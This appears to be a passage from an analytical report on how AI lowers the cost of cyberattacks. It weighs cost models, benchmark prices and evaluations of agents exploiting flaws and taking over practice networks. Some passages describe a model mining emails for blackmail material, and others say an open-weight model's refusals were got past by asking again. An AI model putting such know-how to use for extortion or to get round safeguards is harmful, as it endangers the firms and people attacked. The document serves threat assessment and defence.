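The formulas also describe only attackers who want money. A government that wants to shut down a power station, or an activist who wants to embarrass a company, can run an attack that would never earn back its cost. Cheaper attacks help them too, but the number of targets they choose depends more on politics than on how wealth is distributed among potential targets.

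### Steps that stay expensive

AI is unlikely to cut the cost of every step of an attack by the same proportion. Suppose that $8,000 of a $10,000 attack goes on searching for a way in and moving through the network, and that AI makes this work ten times cheaper. The $8,000 falls to $800, but the other $2,000, spent perhaps on negotiating with the victim and laundering the ransom, stays the same. The whole attack now costs $2,800, which is only about 3.6 times cheaper.

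In general, if AI divides the cost of a share s of the attack by a factor k, the new cost is

(1 − s) + s/k

times the old one. With s = 0.8 and k = 10, that is 0.2 + 0.08, or 0.28. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it.

In the example, the smallest worthwhile victim is now worth $28,000 instead of $10,000. At α = 1.2, the number of worthwhile targets rises by a factor of about 4.6 rather than 16, and their combined value by a factor of about 1.3 rather than 1.6. At α = 2, the number rises by a factor of about 13 rather than 100, and the combined value by a factor of about 3.6 rather than 10.

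Making the model better at the work it already does cannot raise these figures much. Even if AI did the $8,000 of work for free, the attack would still cost $2,000, a fifth of the original cost, and at α = 1.2 there would be about seven times as many worthwhile targets. This limit can change, though, because cheaper break-ins give criminals more reason to automate their negotiations.

### Why most people escape attack

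Criminals leave most people alone, even those with poor defences. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that this is because someone attacking millions of people at once needs the whole campaign to make money. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Security advice often treats a person as only as safe as their weakest point, because a determined attacker will find it, but Florêncio and Herley argue that this doesn't apply to attacks on millions of people.

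Herley distinguishes scalable attacks such as spam, whose total cost barely rises with the number of victims, from non-scalable ones such as carefully researched fraud, which take some effort for each victim. Herley's 2010 paper compares the two using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, the same money would have paid for 386 attacks that each took an hour of work at the minimum wage. To match the spammer, someone working by hand would need to succeed far more often or choose much richer victims.

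In one experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for a phishing message aimed at them personally, compared with 16% for a generic one. In the spam campaign, though, a 4.5-fold improvement would have been worth paying for only if it added less than about $0.00002 to the cost of each email, which is too little to pay a human writer. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $60 to $100 having inexpensive AI models read half a million emails in search of passwords and other secrets. That is $0.00012 to $0.0002 per email, at least six times that limit. Reading an email is a different task from writing one, and AI prices have been falling, but the comparison suggests that AI makes personal attention cheap enough for many crimes, though not yet for the least profitable ones.

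By Herley's definition, an AI agent's attack is not scalable, because the agent uses computing power on every target, so attacking twice as many costs about twice as much. Zhuo and colleagues describe the additional cost of probing thousands of targets as almost nothing, which is a bit strong. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports average costs between about $5 and $35 for each exploit that an AI system attempted on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks). These sums are tiny for someone attacking a company but not for someone attacking a household. Herley reports that criminals were paying $100 to $180 for access to a thousand hijacked computers, or less than 20 cents each. An attacker who spent $5 to hijack one of those computers would lose money, so cheap agents make attacks on firms profitable well before attacks on ordinary people, unless attackers find a way to get more money out of each person.

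#### Finding victims who will pay

Attackers also have to work out whom to attack. Herley gives an example in which one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The attacker then has to find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. This is very hard, since even mammograms, which doctors have spent decades improving, are only about 14.5 times more likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer than for a woman without it.

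In the same example, if each attempt became ten times cheaper, one success in 200 would be enough, and the feature would need to be only 50 times more common among profitable victims. The attacker would still struggle, but could make many more mistakes without losing money. Herley's argument that most profitable victims escape is strongest when attacks are expensive, so AI weakens it by making attacks cheaper, even if it doesn't help criminals choose their victims.

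#### Reusing old exploits

Most attackers also use very few of the flaws available to them. Earlier studies cited in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) found that criminals attacking the web at large used only about 100 of the roughly 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Exploit kits, which are ready-made packages that criminals buy or rent, usually contain just three or four exploits. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018), which reports that figure, also finds that attackers kept using the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale.

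Allodi and colleagues explain this with a model of a "work-averse" attacker, who must pay a large fixed cost to build a new exploit but very little to keep using an old one. The attacker waits to build a new exploit until so many victims have installed the patch that the old one is no longer profitable. The researchers tested the model on two million records of attacks that the security firm Symantec detected. Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common pattern for each type of software they studied. After an initial attack, a computer remained more likely to be attacked through the same flaw than a different one for about 800 days. The records run only to the early 2010s, and the results were less clear for servers than for browser plug-ins.

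In Allodi and colleagues' model, attackers reuse exploits because new ones are expensive, so the cheaper a new exploit becomes, the sooner it is worth having. If the cost falls to zero, the model allows for the "all-powerful" attacker of traditional security advice, who may use any flaw at any time. As long as old exploits keep working, criminals may well have more than they need, and an AI model that produces new ones may change little. But Allodi and colleagues' data describe what attackers did while exploits were costly, and their theory predicts a change if AI makes exploits cheap.

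#### Turning access into money

The sceptics' strongest argument may be that breaking in is only part of an attack. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves who steal banking passwords need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on irreversibly, often without understanding what they are doing. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, more than the supply of passwords, limits this kind of theft. This would explain why criminals sell stolen passwords for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. An AI model that stole ten times as many passwords would mostly lower the price of passwords.

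Spam has the same weakness. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million.

The limit on cashing out matters much more for stolen passwords than for ransomware attacks on firms that can't work without their files. Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay. The victim sends the money directly, so the gang doesn't need a mule to empty anyone's bank account. Carlini and colleagues consider the cost of making money this way relatively low and point out that criminals can already get plenty of tools for it. Herley mentioned ransomware only as a possible strategy that works best against people without good backups. Gangs still have to persuade victims to pay, and WannaCry collected about a dollar or less per infected computer, though its purpose may not have been money.

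### Are attackers scarce?

Another explanation for why so many badly defended firms escape attack is that there are too few skilled criminals. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, calls this "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale*. Like Meserole, it expects small firms, such as a software firm with 50 employees, to lose the protection of not being worth an expert's time.

A firm may escape attack because skilled attackers are scarce or because attacking it wouldn't be profitable, and the two reasons lead to different predictions about the effect of AI. In the earlier example, 1,000 firms are worth attacking at $10,000 each. Suppose only two gangs have a specialist able to do the work, and each specialist can handle 125 firms a year. Together they attack 250 firms and leave 750 profitable targets alone. Agents able to replace the specialists could quadruple the number of attacks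 even if the cost of each one didn't fall. If criminals were already attacking every worthwhile firm, attacks would increase only as lower costs made smaller firms profitable to attack.

Murphy and Stone think that skilled labour was the main limit on attacks before AI. They point out that people with the right skills can often earn a good living legally, and that surveys show far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers to exploit them. They call companies that invest little in security "trailing-edge organizations". In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% required a second login check. Many such firms spend more on security only after an attack. This made some sense when attacks were rare, but a sudden increase would reach these firms before they had prepared.

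The survey figures show that many firms are easy to break into, but they don't show that attacking them would be profitable. Herley could accept the figures and still argue that criminals ignore these firms because they have too little money worth taking. The two explanations, too few specialists and too little profit, also overlap, because a shortage of specialists raises their fees and therefore the cost of an attack. AI would probably address both, first by filling the gap left by missing specialists and then by making smaller firms worth attacking.

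Irregular also argues that AI can have these effects while a person still directs the attack. This fits the bottleneck arithmetic, since speeding up the most expensive steps saves most of the money. Irregular cites its own tests, including a difficult codebreaking task that models could not solve until recently. But it gives no prices for whole attacks, so how much cheaper AI makes them in practice needs to be measured. Irregular also has a commercial interest in convincing companies that the threat is growing.

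#### The risk of getting caught

Fear of arrest also discourages attacks, and AI may not reduce it. Police have caught criminals who attacked victims in other countries, and governments sometimes rein in gangs whose attacks cause diplomatic trouble. If a criminal treats the risk of prison as equivalent to $3,000 per attack, that amount stays the same, like the expensive steps in the earlier example, while AI makes everything else cheaper.

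Murphy and Stone expect this deterrent to weaken as well. Investigators often identify attackers by their habits, such as the tools they reuse or the hours they work, but an AI agent could write new tools and work around the clock. Murphy and Stone admit that investigators will get better data and methods too, and they expect attackers to benefit mainly in the short term. They also reject the idea that criminals will hold back to avoid provoking governments, because criminals can't always foresee how much damage they will do and a larger number of attackers would find it harder to agree on restraint. This prediction about how people will behave is less certain than the cost calculations. An attack on 5,000 firms also gives investigators many more chances to find a mistake than an attack on one.

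### Getting more out of each victim

AI can also raise v, the value of each victim, which increases criminals' income more than lowering c does. In the Pareto calculation at α = 1.2, halving the cost of an attack gives attackers about 2.3 times as many worthwhile targets but only 15% more income. Doubling the value of every victim multiplies both the number of targets and the income by about 2.3, because attackers also earn more from the victims they were already attacking.

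Carlini and colleagues argue that AI can do this by tailoring extortion to each victim. Most ransomware makes the same threat to everybody, since studying each victim's files would take too long. A person with good backups may pay nothing to get their files back, yet pay a great deal to keep one of their emails private. Carlini and colleagues say that criminals have had to choose between simple attacks on many people and careful attacks on a few, and that AI could let them do both.

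To test part of this, they used about half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of each employee's emails in turn and asked it to describe everyone the person was writing to. Without further help, the model correctly worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. It had to infer this from ordinary messages about groceries and lifts to work, so a keyword search would have missed it.

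Running the model on all 150 people cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars each. In 2025, the authors said some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected falling prices to change that. Prices were already falling, as a newer model found passwords in the emails more accurately than GPT-4 at about a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. The authors also found that less popular software was becoming easier to attack. Another AI model examined 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each for $270 and found 19 real flaws, three of them serious. The authors considered this too expensive for criminals at the time. Only one of the developers they warned replied and fixed the problem.

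Since then, AI systems have become much better at hacking, so the paper's claim that models could not yet match human experts is out of date. The paper's evidence on extortion has other weaknesses. People in 2001 wrote things in work emails that they might now put in a private message, so the Enron collection may contain more secrets than a typical modern inbox. The experiment also stopped once the model had found the secret. A blackmailer would still have to contact the employee, convince him that the threat was real and collect the money, and some victims would go to the police instead of paying.

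## What AI does to the measured cost of an attack

Under the profit condition, the smallest payout worth pursuing is c/p, which is also the average cost of a successful attack. Measuring c/p would therefore show how far AI lowers the payout an attacker needs from a victim. Researchers have published many cost figures for attacks by AI agents, and most are only a few dollars. But almost all of them come from practice systems that nobody was defending, and some are costs per attempt, which can be far below the cost per success.

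### From the cost of an attempt to the cost of a success

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed, as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. An attacker has more bills to pay than an evaluator does. Somebody has to check whether each apparent success is real, many targets turn out to have no usable flaw, and building the system costs money before the first attempt. With these included,

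cost per success = (c + h) ÷ (q × r) + F ÷ N

Here c is the price of running the agent once, h is the cost of checking the result, q is the share of targets with a flaw the agent could exploit, and r is the agent's success rate on those targets. F is the set-up cost, and N is the number of successes it is spread over. The product q × r equals p in the profit condition.

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and works on one in five vulnerable targets. The attempts alone then cost $10 per success. If a person also spends $3 worth of time checking each result, a success costs $25. If only one target in ten is vulnerable and the agent can't tell which, it costs $250. Spreading a $5,000 set-up cost over 100 successes adds $50, for a total of $300 per success.

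Laboratory tests usually leave most of this out. Researchers build or choose each target to contain a flaw, so q is 1. Checking costs almost nothing because many tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent proves it got in by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag.

The cost also depends on how long the attacker lets the agent work. Companies charge for model use by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. AISI expects the cost per success to be very high when the token budget is too small for the agent to succeed, to fall as the budget grows, and to rise again as runs continue long after the agent has made a fatal mistake. Tests by AISI and Irregular on difficult tasks showed this pattern.

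AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget at the same price per token, the longer runs would cost 25 times as much and succeed six times as often, so each success would cost about four times as much. A criminal with thousands of possible victims would do better to use short runs and move on to the next victim after a failure, while one who has to get into a particular company might pay for long runs. Even so, AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

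### DeepMind's search for the expensive steps

Rodriguez and colleagues started from the attack itself and asked which of its steps AI could make cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, in which people had asked for help with things like researching known flaws or writing more persuasive scam emails. They combined these with records of ordinary attacks and chose seven types that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

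- phishing;
- malware, including ransomware;
- denial of service, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two computers;
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit;
- attacks that use zero-days.

To find the bottlenecks, the researchers used incident records from Google's security firm Mandiant and asked ten Google offensive security experts to price thirteen famous attacks, including WannaCry and the 2013 theft of customer data from the retailer Target. The experts estimated how many days a Google specialist of medium skill would need to repeat each stage without AI, and the cost of equipment and other expenses. The researchers converted the days to money at $500,000 a year.

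Weaponization, the stage of preparing exploits and malicious software, took about 36% of the cost on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks. Reconnaissance took 19% and was a bottleneck in seven. Actions on objectives took 18%, or 11% without one very expensive case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. These numbers are rough because one or two people priced each attack, and a specialist at Google costs far more to employ than most criminals do.

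In the third stage, the researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, inexpensive Google model, on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from a company called Pattern Labs, allowing it up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: four of the eight easy challenges, four of the 28 medium ones, one of the 12 hard ones, and both of the simple checks that it could follow instructions. It often made small errors in its commands, which ruined longer tasks, or kept trying slight variations of an approach that had already failed.

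The model succeeded 40% of the time at staying hidden, 30% at writing malicious software, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues placed staying hidden mainly in the installation and command-and-control stages, which together made up less than a tenth of the cost in the expert survey. So the model was strongest in the stages where there was least to save, and even if it had done both at no cost, an average attack would have cost about 10% less.

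Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models of that time mainly added speed and scale. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, likewise thought these models were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough abilities on their own. The study compared AI's effect on costs to inflation, which economists track by pricing the same basket of goods each year. However, it reported success rates and left measuring the costs to later work.

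### How far models have moved since

Google kept using the 12 hard challenges, and its newer models solved many more of them. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives six solved for the Gemini 2.5 models and 11 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with one for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks, because in the newer tests Google ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if a single run succeeded. At $10 a run, a challenge solved once in 200 tries would cost $2,000 per success and one solved every time would cost $10, but both would count equally towards the 11.

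Google had also built 13 harder challenges, each a whole attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, which helped persuade Google in November 2025 that the model had not reached its cyber threshold. By the following spring, other companies' models were completing multi-stage attacks on AISI's practice networks.

The length of the tasks that models can complete shows the same trend. AISI estimates how long each of its self-contained cyber tasks takes a human expert, then works out the length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts that length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved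 all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt, within 2.5 million tokens.

### Prices for exploiting known flaws

The cheapest attacks use flaws that are already public. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, cites earlier work in which GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, exploited such flaws for a few dollars each. The survey treats this as cheaper than hiring a human attacker.

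*Mako* (2026) describes an agent that attacks web applications, using a cheap Google model for most of the work and a stronger one as a fallback. A run through 104 practice targets cost $478.99, or about $4.61 per solved target, which implies that the agent solved every one. The paper calls the extra cost of turning a web address into a working exploit negligible. That claim is too strong for an arbitrary web address, because every practice target had a flaw to find. If only one real site in 50 had a flaw, and the agent spent as much on each of the other 49, a success would cost about $230.

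RAND has the best comparison with people. In an earlier study, novices and technically skilled participants tried a set of capture-the-flag challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. They had eight hours but almost never solved the harder ones, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. It solved each challenge in under an hour, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 and prompts with no real cyber knowledge. The whole set cost less than $20, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

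For the hard challenges, this changes cost per success more than any fall in price could, because a novice who fails every time has no successes to divide the cost by. The improvement came from better models and from replacing a chatbot that gives advice with an agent that does the work. Part of the low price may be accidental, because the researchers saw one model pick up where another had left off on the same target, which saved time and money.

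*ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can write an exploit for a flaw the attacker already knows about. With a two-hour limit and the standard defences of modern software switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Switching the defences on cut success rates substantially, though not to zero. If a defence cuts the success rate from 40% to 10% and the agent uses the same number of tokens per attempt, each success costs four times as much.

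AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were much cheaper than the closed models they roughly matched on self-contained tasks. The comparison counts only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so the cost per attempt equals the cost per success. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models came out four to five months after the ones they matched, so the price of a given skill can fall by a factor of between 2.5 and 45 within half a year. AISI used advertised prices, and an attacker's real costs could differ.

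#### What the saving is measured against

These prices are low, but the saving depends on what the attacker would otherwise have paid. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that free, openly available programs already contain exploits for many known flaws. If the attacker could have used one of those, an agent that writes the same exploit for $5 saves no money on the exploit, although it may save the time of the person who would have run it. If the attacker would have had to buy an exploit, the paper suggests a price of perhaps $10,000 to $50,000, depending on how new and reliable it is. In that case the agent saves thousands of dollars if its exploit is as good.

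That condition is hard to meet. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) accepts that AI makes it cheaper to read unfamiliar code and test ideas about where it might break, but denies that this lowers the price of a production exploit chain, a series of exploits that works reliably on real devices, to the cost of running a model. An exploit that works once on one machine counts as a success in a laboratory, but a criminal needs it to work on machines with different settings and software versions.

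### Prices for finding flaws

Discovery is a different task because an agent may search a lot of code that contains no flaws. It can still be very cheap for simple and common types of flaw. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested a system on packages of reusable code for Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript programs. The system looked for places where untrusted input could reach a dangerous command, then wrote an exploit to confirm each suspected flaw. It spent about 9 cents per package.

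The paper also gives a cost of 8.4 cents per valid exploit, but this is the average spent on packages where the system succeeded and omits the money spent on packages where it failed. A third figure, 5 cents, is lower because one package can yield several exploits. The three figures are close here, but in a search where most targets had no flaw, the first two could stay at a few cents while each exploit found actually cost dollars. Finding zero-days in well-defended software costs far more and falls under the novelty criterion.

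Anthropic's study of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically, falls between known flaws and new ones. According to *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, a brief on the technology news site OODA Loop, the researchers built a benchmark of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Some of those thefts happened after March 2025, when the models' training data ends, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found flaws worth a combined $4.6 million in the contracts from these later thefts.

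The $4.6 million is what a thief could have taken, so it belongs with the victim's value v in the profit condition and doesn't measure the cost of an attack. Every contract was known to be exploitable, so the agents wasted no money on secure ones. The study is still unusually close to real crime in one respect, because whoever exploits a smart contract gets the money directly, without negotiating a ransom.

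### Whole attacks on practice networks

AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that an attacker has to work through in order, to test whether an agent can link many steps together. Separate challenges don't test this. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to go from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours.

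AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete success on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

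A run of 100 million tokens, AISI's limit, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of the three finished the range, so ten runs with Opus 4.6 would cost $850 and still not produce a complete attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest, made the least progress. An unfinished run can still be useful, because a skilled person could take over where the agent stalled and save some of the 20 hours.

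AISI gives no price for its Mythos Preview runs, but a rough estimate is possible. If a run costs $85 and six runs in ten succeed, a completed attack would cost about $140. If a run costs five times as much and three in ten succeed, it would cost about $1,400. At DeepMind's figure of $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, the human expert's 20 hours would cost $5,000. The agent would then be about 3.5 to 35 times cheaper for this part of an attack, assuming the expert always succeeds.

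The network in this comparison is much easier to attack than many real ones. The agent starts with access to it, so the comparison leaves out the cost of getting in. The network has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access, and that the tests can't show how it would do against well-defended ones.

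### What laboratory prices leave out

The Ransomware 3.0 prototype, a research program in which an AI model directs a ransomware attack, used about 23,000 tokens per run, which cost about $0.70. This laboratory figure covers only computing, and most of a real gang's costs would be for other things.

Defenders are probably the largest omission from the measured costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), citing a March 2026 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reports the Centre's view that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at staying hidden. The likely explanation is that DeepMind set challenges in which hiding was the goal, whereas an agent told only to break in has no particular reason to be discreet. If defenders stopped three out of four attacks that would have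 worked in a laboratory, the cost per success would rise fourfold, even before counting the risk that an alarm leads to a patch or an arrest. Attackers could tell their agents to be quieter, but that might take more tokens.

Criminals also pay staff and suppliers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* cites an estimate of $100,000 a month for some ransomware groups, but calls the figure doubtful because it's unclear what kind of group it describes. Many gangs rent their ransomware from a provider that takes about 20% of each ransom. That would be $40,000 of a $200,000 ransom, so it would hardly matter whether the agent cost $5 or $50. AI might reduce this cost if it let gangs write their own ransomware instead of renting it.

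Access to a model can also add to the cost of an attack. Companies that sell closed models can monitor how customers use them and ban attackers, so a criminal may have to keep replacing accounts or find ways around the safeguards. Open-weight models remove that cost. AISI met few refusals when it tested recent ones, and it got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's by asking again. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so the cost of evading a company's safeguards may protect victims for only about that long.

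None of these studies priced the risk of arrest, negotiating with victims or laundering payments, all of which add to the costs measured in the laboratory.

### How much cheaper, step by step

The table applies the evidence to the cost shares from DeepMind's expert survey, rounded to whole numbers. The last two columns are judgements. The cautious column assumes that AI speeds up a person at the steps where agents have done well and changes nothing elsewhere. The generous column assumes that agents do nearly all the technical work and that defenders don't interfere.

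| Stage | Share of cost without AI | Evidence on AI's effect | Cautious: times cheaper | Generous: times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19% | Agents explore practice networks; few prices | 2 | 10 |
| Weaponization | 36% | Exploits for known flaws cost dollars, but real defences cut success | 2 | 10 |
| Delivery | 8% | No price for a whole delivery step | 1 | 10 |
| Exploitation | 10% | About $5 per practice web target; hard challenges now solvable | 2 | 10 |
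| Installation | 3% | Agents take over undefended networks | 2 | 10 |
| Command and control | 6% | Little beyond tests of staying hidden | 1 | 10 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | Agents can find valuable data; getting paid is unmeasured | 1 | 2 |
| Whole attack | 100% | | about 1.5 | about 6 |

Some individual tasks have become hundreds of times cheaper, but Amdahl's law limits the saving on the whole attack. Even if AI made every stage before the actions on objectives free, the average attack in the survey would be only about 5.6 times cheaper, or nine times if SolarWinds is excluded. Google's February 2025 threshold required a tenfold saving on high-impact attacks. On these figures, a model could meet it only by also cutting the cost of what attackers do once they are inside.

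Attacks on small firms, by contrast, usually rely on existing exploits, so weaponization costs little and most of the money goes on the hours a person spends inside each network. The Last Ones is a fair stand-in for that work, and there AI cut the cost by a factor of 3.5 to 35. If each attack also needs $2,000 worth of negotiating and laundering, as in the earlier example, the total falls from $7,000 to between about $2,100 and $3,400, a two- to threefold reduction. To cut the cost much further, a gang would need AI to handle the extortion as well as the break-in.

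## What counts as a new kind of attack, and why it is harder to defend against

Most of the measured prices are for attacks on known flaws, whereas the novelty criterion concerns attacks that defenders have not seen before. These range from an old exploit with a few changed lines to an attack on a kind of flaw that nobody has described, and a defender's chances of stopping the two differ greatly.

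### Four grades of novelty

From the least new to the newest, an attack can use:

1. An adapted exploit. The attacker takes a published exploit and changes it to work on another version of the program or another machine. The flaw is an n-day, so a patch usually exists.
2. A new flaw of a known type. Nobody had noticed this particular mistake, but programmers have made the same sort of mistake thousands of times, such as copying a long message into a space too short for it.
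3. A zero-day in a hardened system. The type of flaw may still be familiar, but the attacker has to get past several defences, often by linking flaws together. A browser runs each web page in a sandbox, a sealed compartment, so a flaw in the page-handling code is of limited use until the attacker finds a second one that opens the compartment.
4. A new class of flaw, or a new method of operation. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers published in January 2018, let one program read another's data by taking advantage of how processors guess which instructions come next. A method of operation is the plan of a whole attack. Hiding malicious code in a trusted supplier's update was once a new method, even when every flaw along the way was ordinary.

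An exploit can also be new when the flaw it uses is old. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that Claude Mythos Preview wrote for one of these flaws, from 2023. The public exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time, which matters to an attacker who may get only one try. It used a method that one of the benchmark's creators had discussed with another researcher and dismissed as too complex. The attack would still belong in the lowest grade if judged by its flaw.

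The table shows the grades alongside OpenAI's current thresholds. Google's threshold is the same for every grade because it is based on expected harm, regardless of how the attack works.

| Grade | What defenders already have | OpenAI threshold that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted exploit | A patch and often a way to detect the attack | High, but only if the model removes a bottleneck to scaling |
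| New flaw of a known type | Tools that search for that type of mistake | High, if the model automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
| Zero-day in a hardened system | Further defences behind the flaw | High in the December 2025 paraphrase; critical if the model succeeds in many critical systems without human help |
| New class of flaw or method | General precautions, such as backups and staff who watch for odd behaviour | Critical, if the model invents and carries out a new strategy against hardened targets |

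Meeting either condition for critical is enough, so a model can reach OpenAI's top level by finding enough familiar kinds of mistakes in well-defended systems. A completely new method would meet neither condition if it worked only against small, badly defended firms.

### Why defenders do worse against new attacks

Security software recognises many attacks by checking activity on a computer against detection rules that describe earlier attacks. Usually no rule fits an attack that uses a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and the maker can't start on a patch until somebody reports the flaw or catches an attacker using it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on a scheme that lets selected organisations use Mythos Preview to secure their software, says that serious flaws found by the model took two weeks to patch on average. Customers then have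 to install the patch.

Defenders can prepare for types of mistake they know. Modern operating systems, for example, shuffle where they keep important code in memory, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, distinguish firm barriers like this one from defences that only make an attack tedious. They expect the second kind to weaken considerably, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and at large scale. Familiar flaws could therefore become harder to defend against even if attackers invent nothing new. Firm barriers still held in some tests. Mythos Preview scanned the core of Linux several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layers of defence stopped it from turning any of them into a working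 remote attack.

Defenders don't have this preparation against a new class of flaw. Before Spectre and Meltdown were discovered, a programmer could check every line of a program and find nothing wrong, because the weakness was in the processor. Processor, operating system and browser makers then had to change their products at roughly the same time, and some of the fixes slowed computers down.

#### How scarce zero-days have been

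Novelty also does harm by giving many people an ability that only a few had. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), the RAND study behind the 22-day median for writing an exploit, shows how valuable that ability was. It used more than 200 exploits to estimate that a zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public, and that outsiders would rediscover only about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, so someone who owned a good exploit could expect to use it for a long time.

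Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2024 one broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. An advertised price is what a buyer says it will pay for the most valuable exploits, and exploits for weaker software cost far less. Google counted about 75 to 100 zero-days that attackers used each year from 2023 to 2025. Attackers surely used others that nobody caught, but even several times that number would be small compared with the tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that become public each year.

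Flaws are plentiful, so attacks were probably limited by a shortage of people who could find a serious one and build a reliable exploit for it. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. Professional testers said some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to become widely available within six to 12 months.

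### What AI has found so far

In late 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep made the best-known early discovery, an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones and computers. A single flaw of this kind was news at the time. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

Less than two years later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. In their simple set-up, each copy of the model received one file from a program's source code, starting with the files most likely to contain a flaw, and a further copy then threw out false or trivial reports. Anthropic published few details of the flaws because software makers had patched fewer than 1% of them, so the broadest claims are hard to check.

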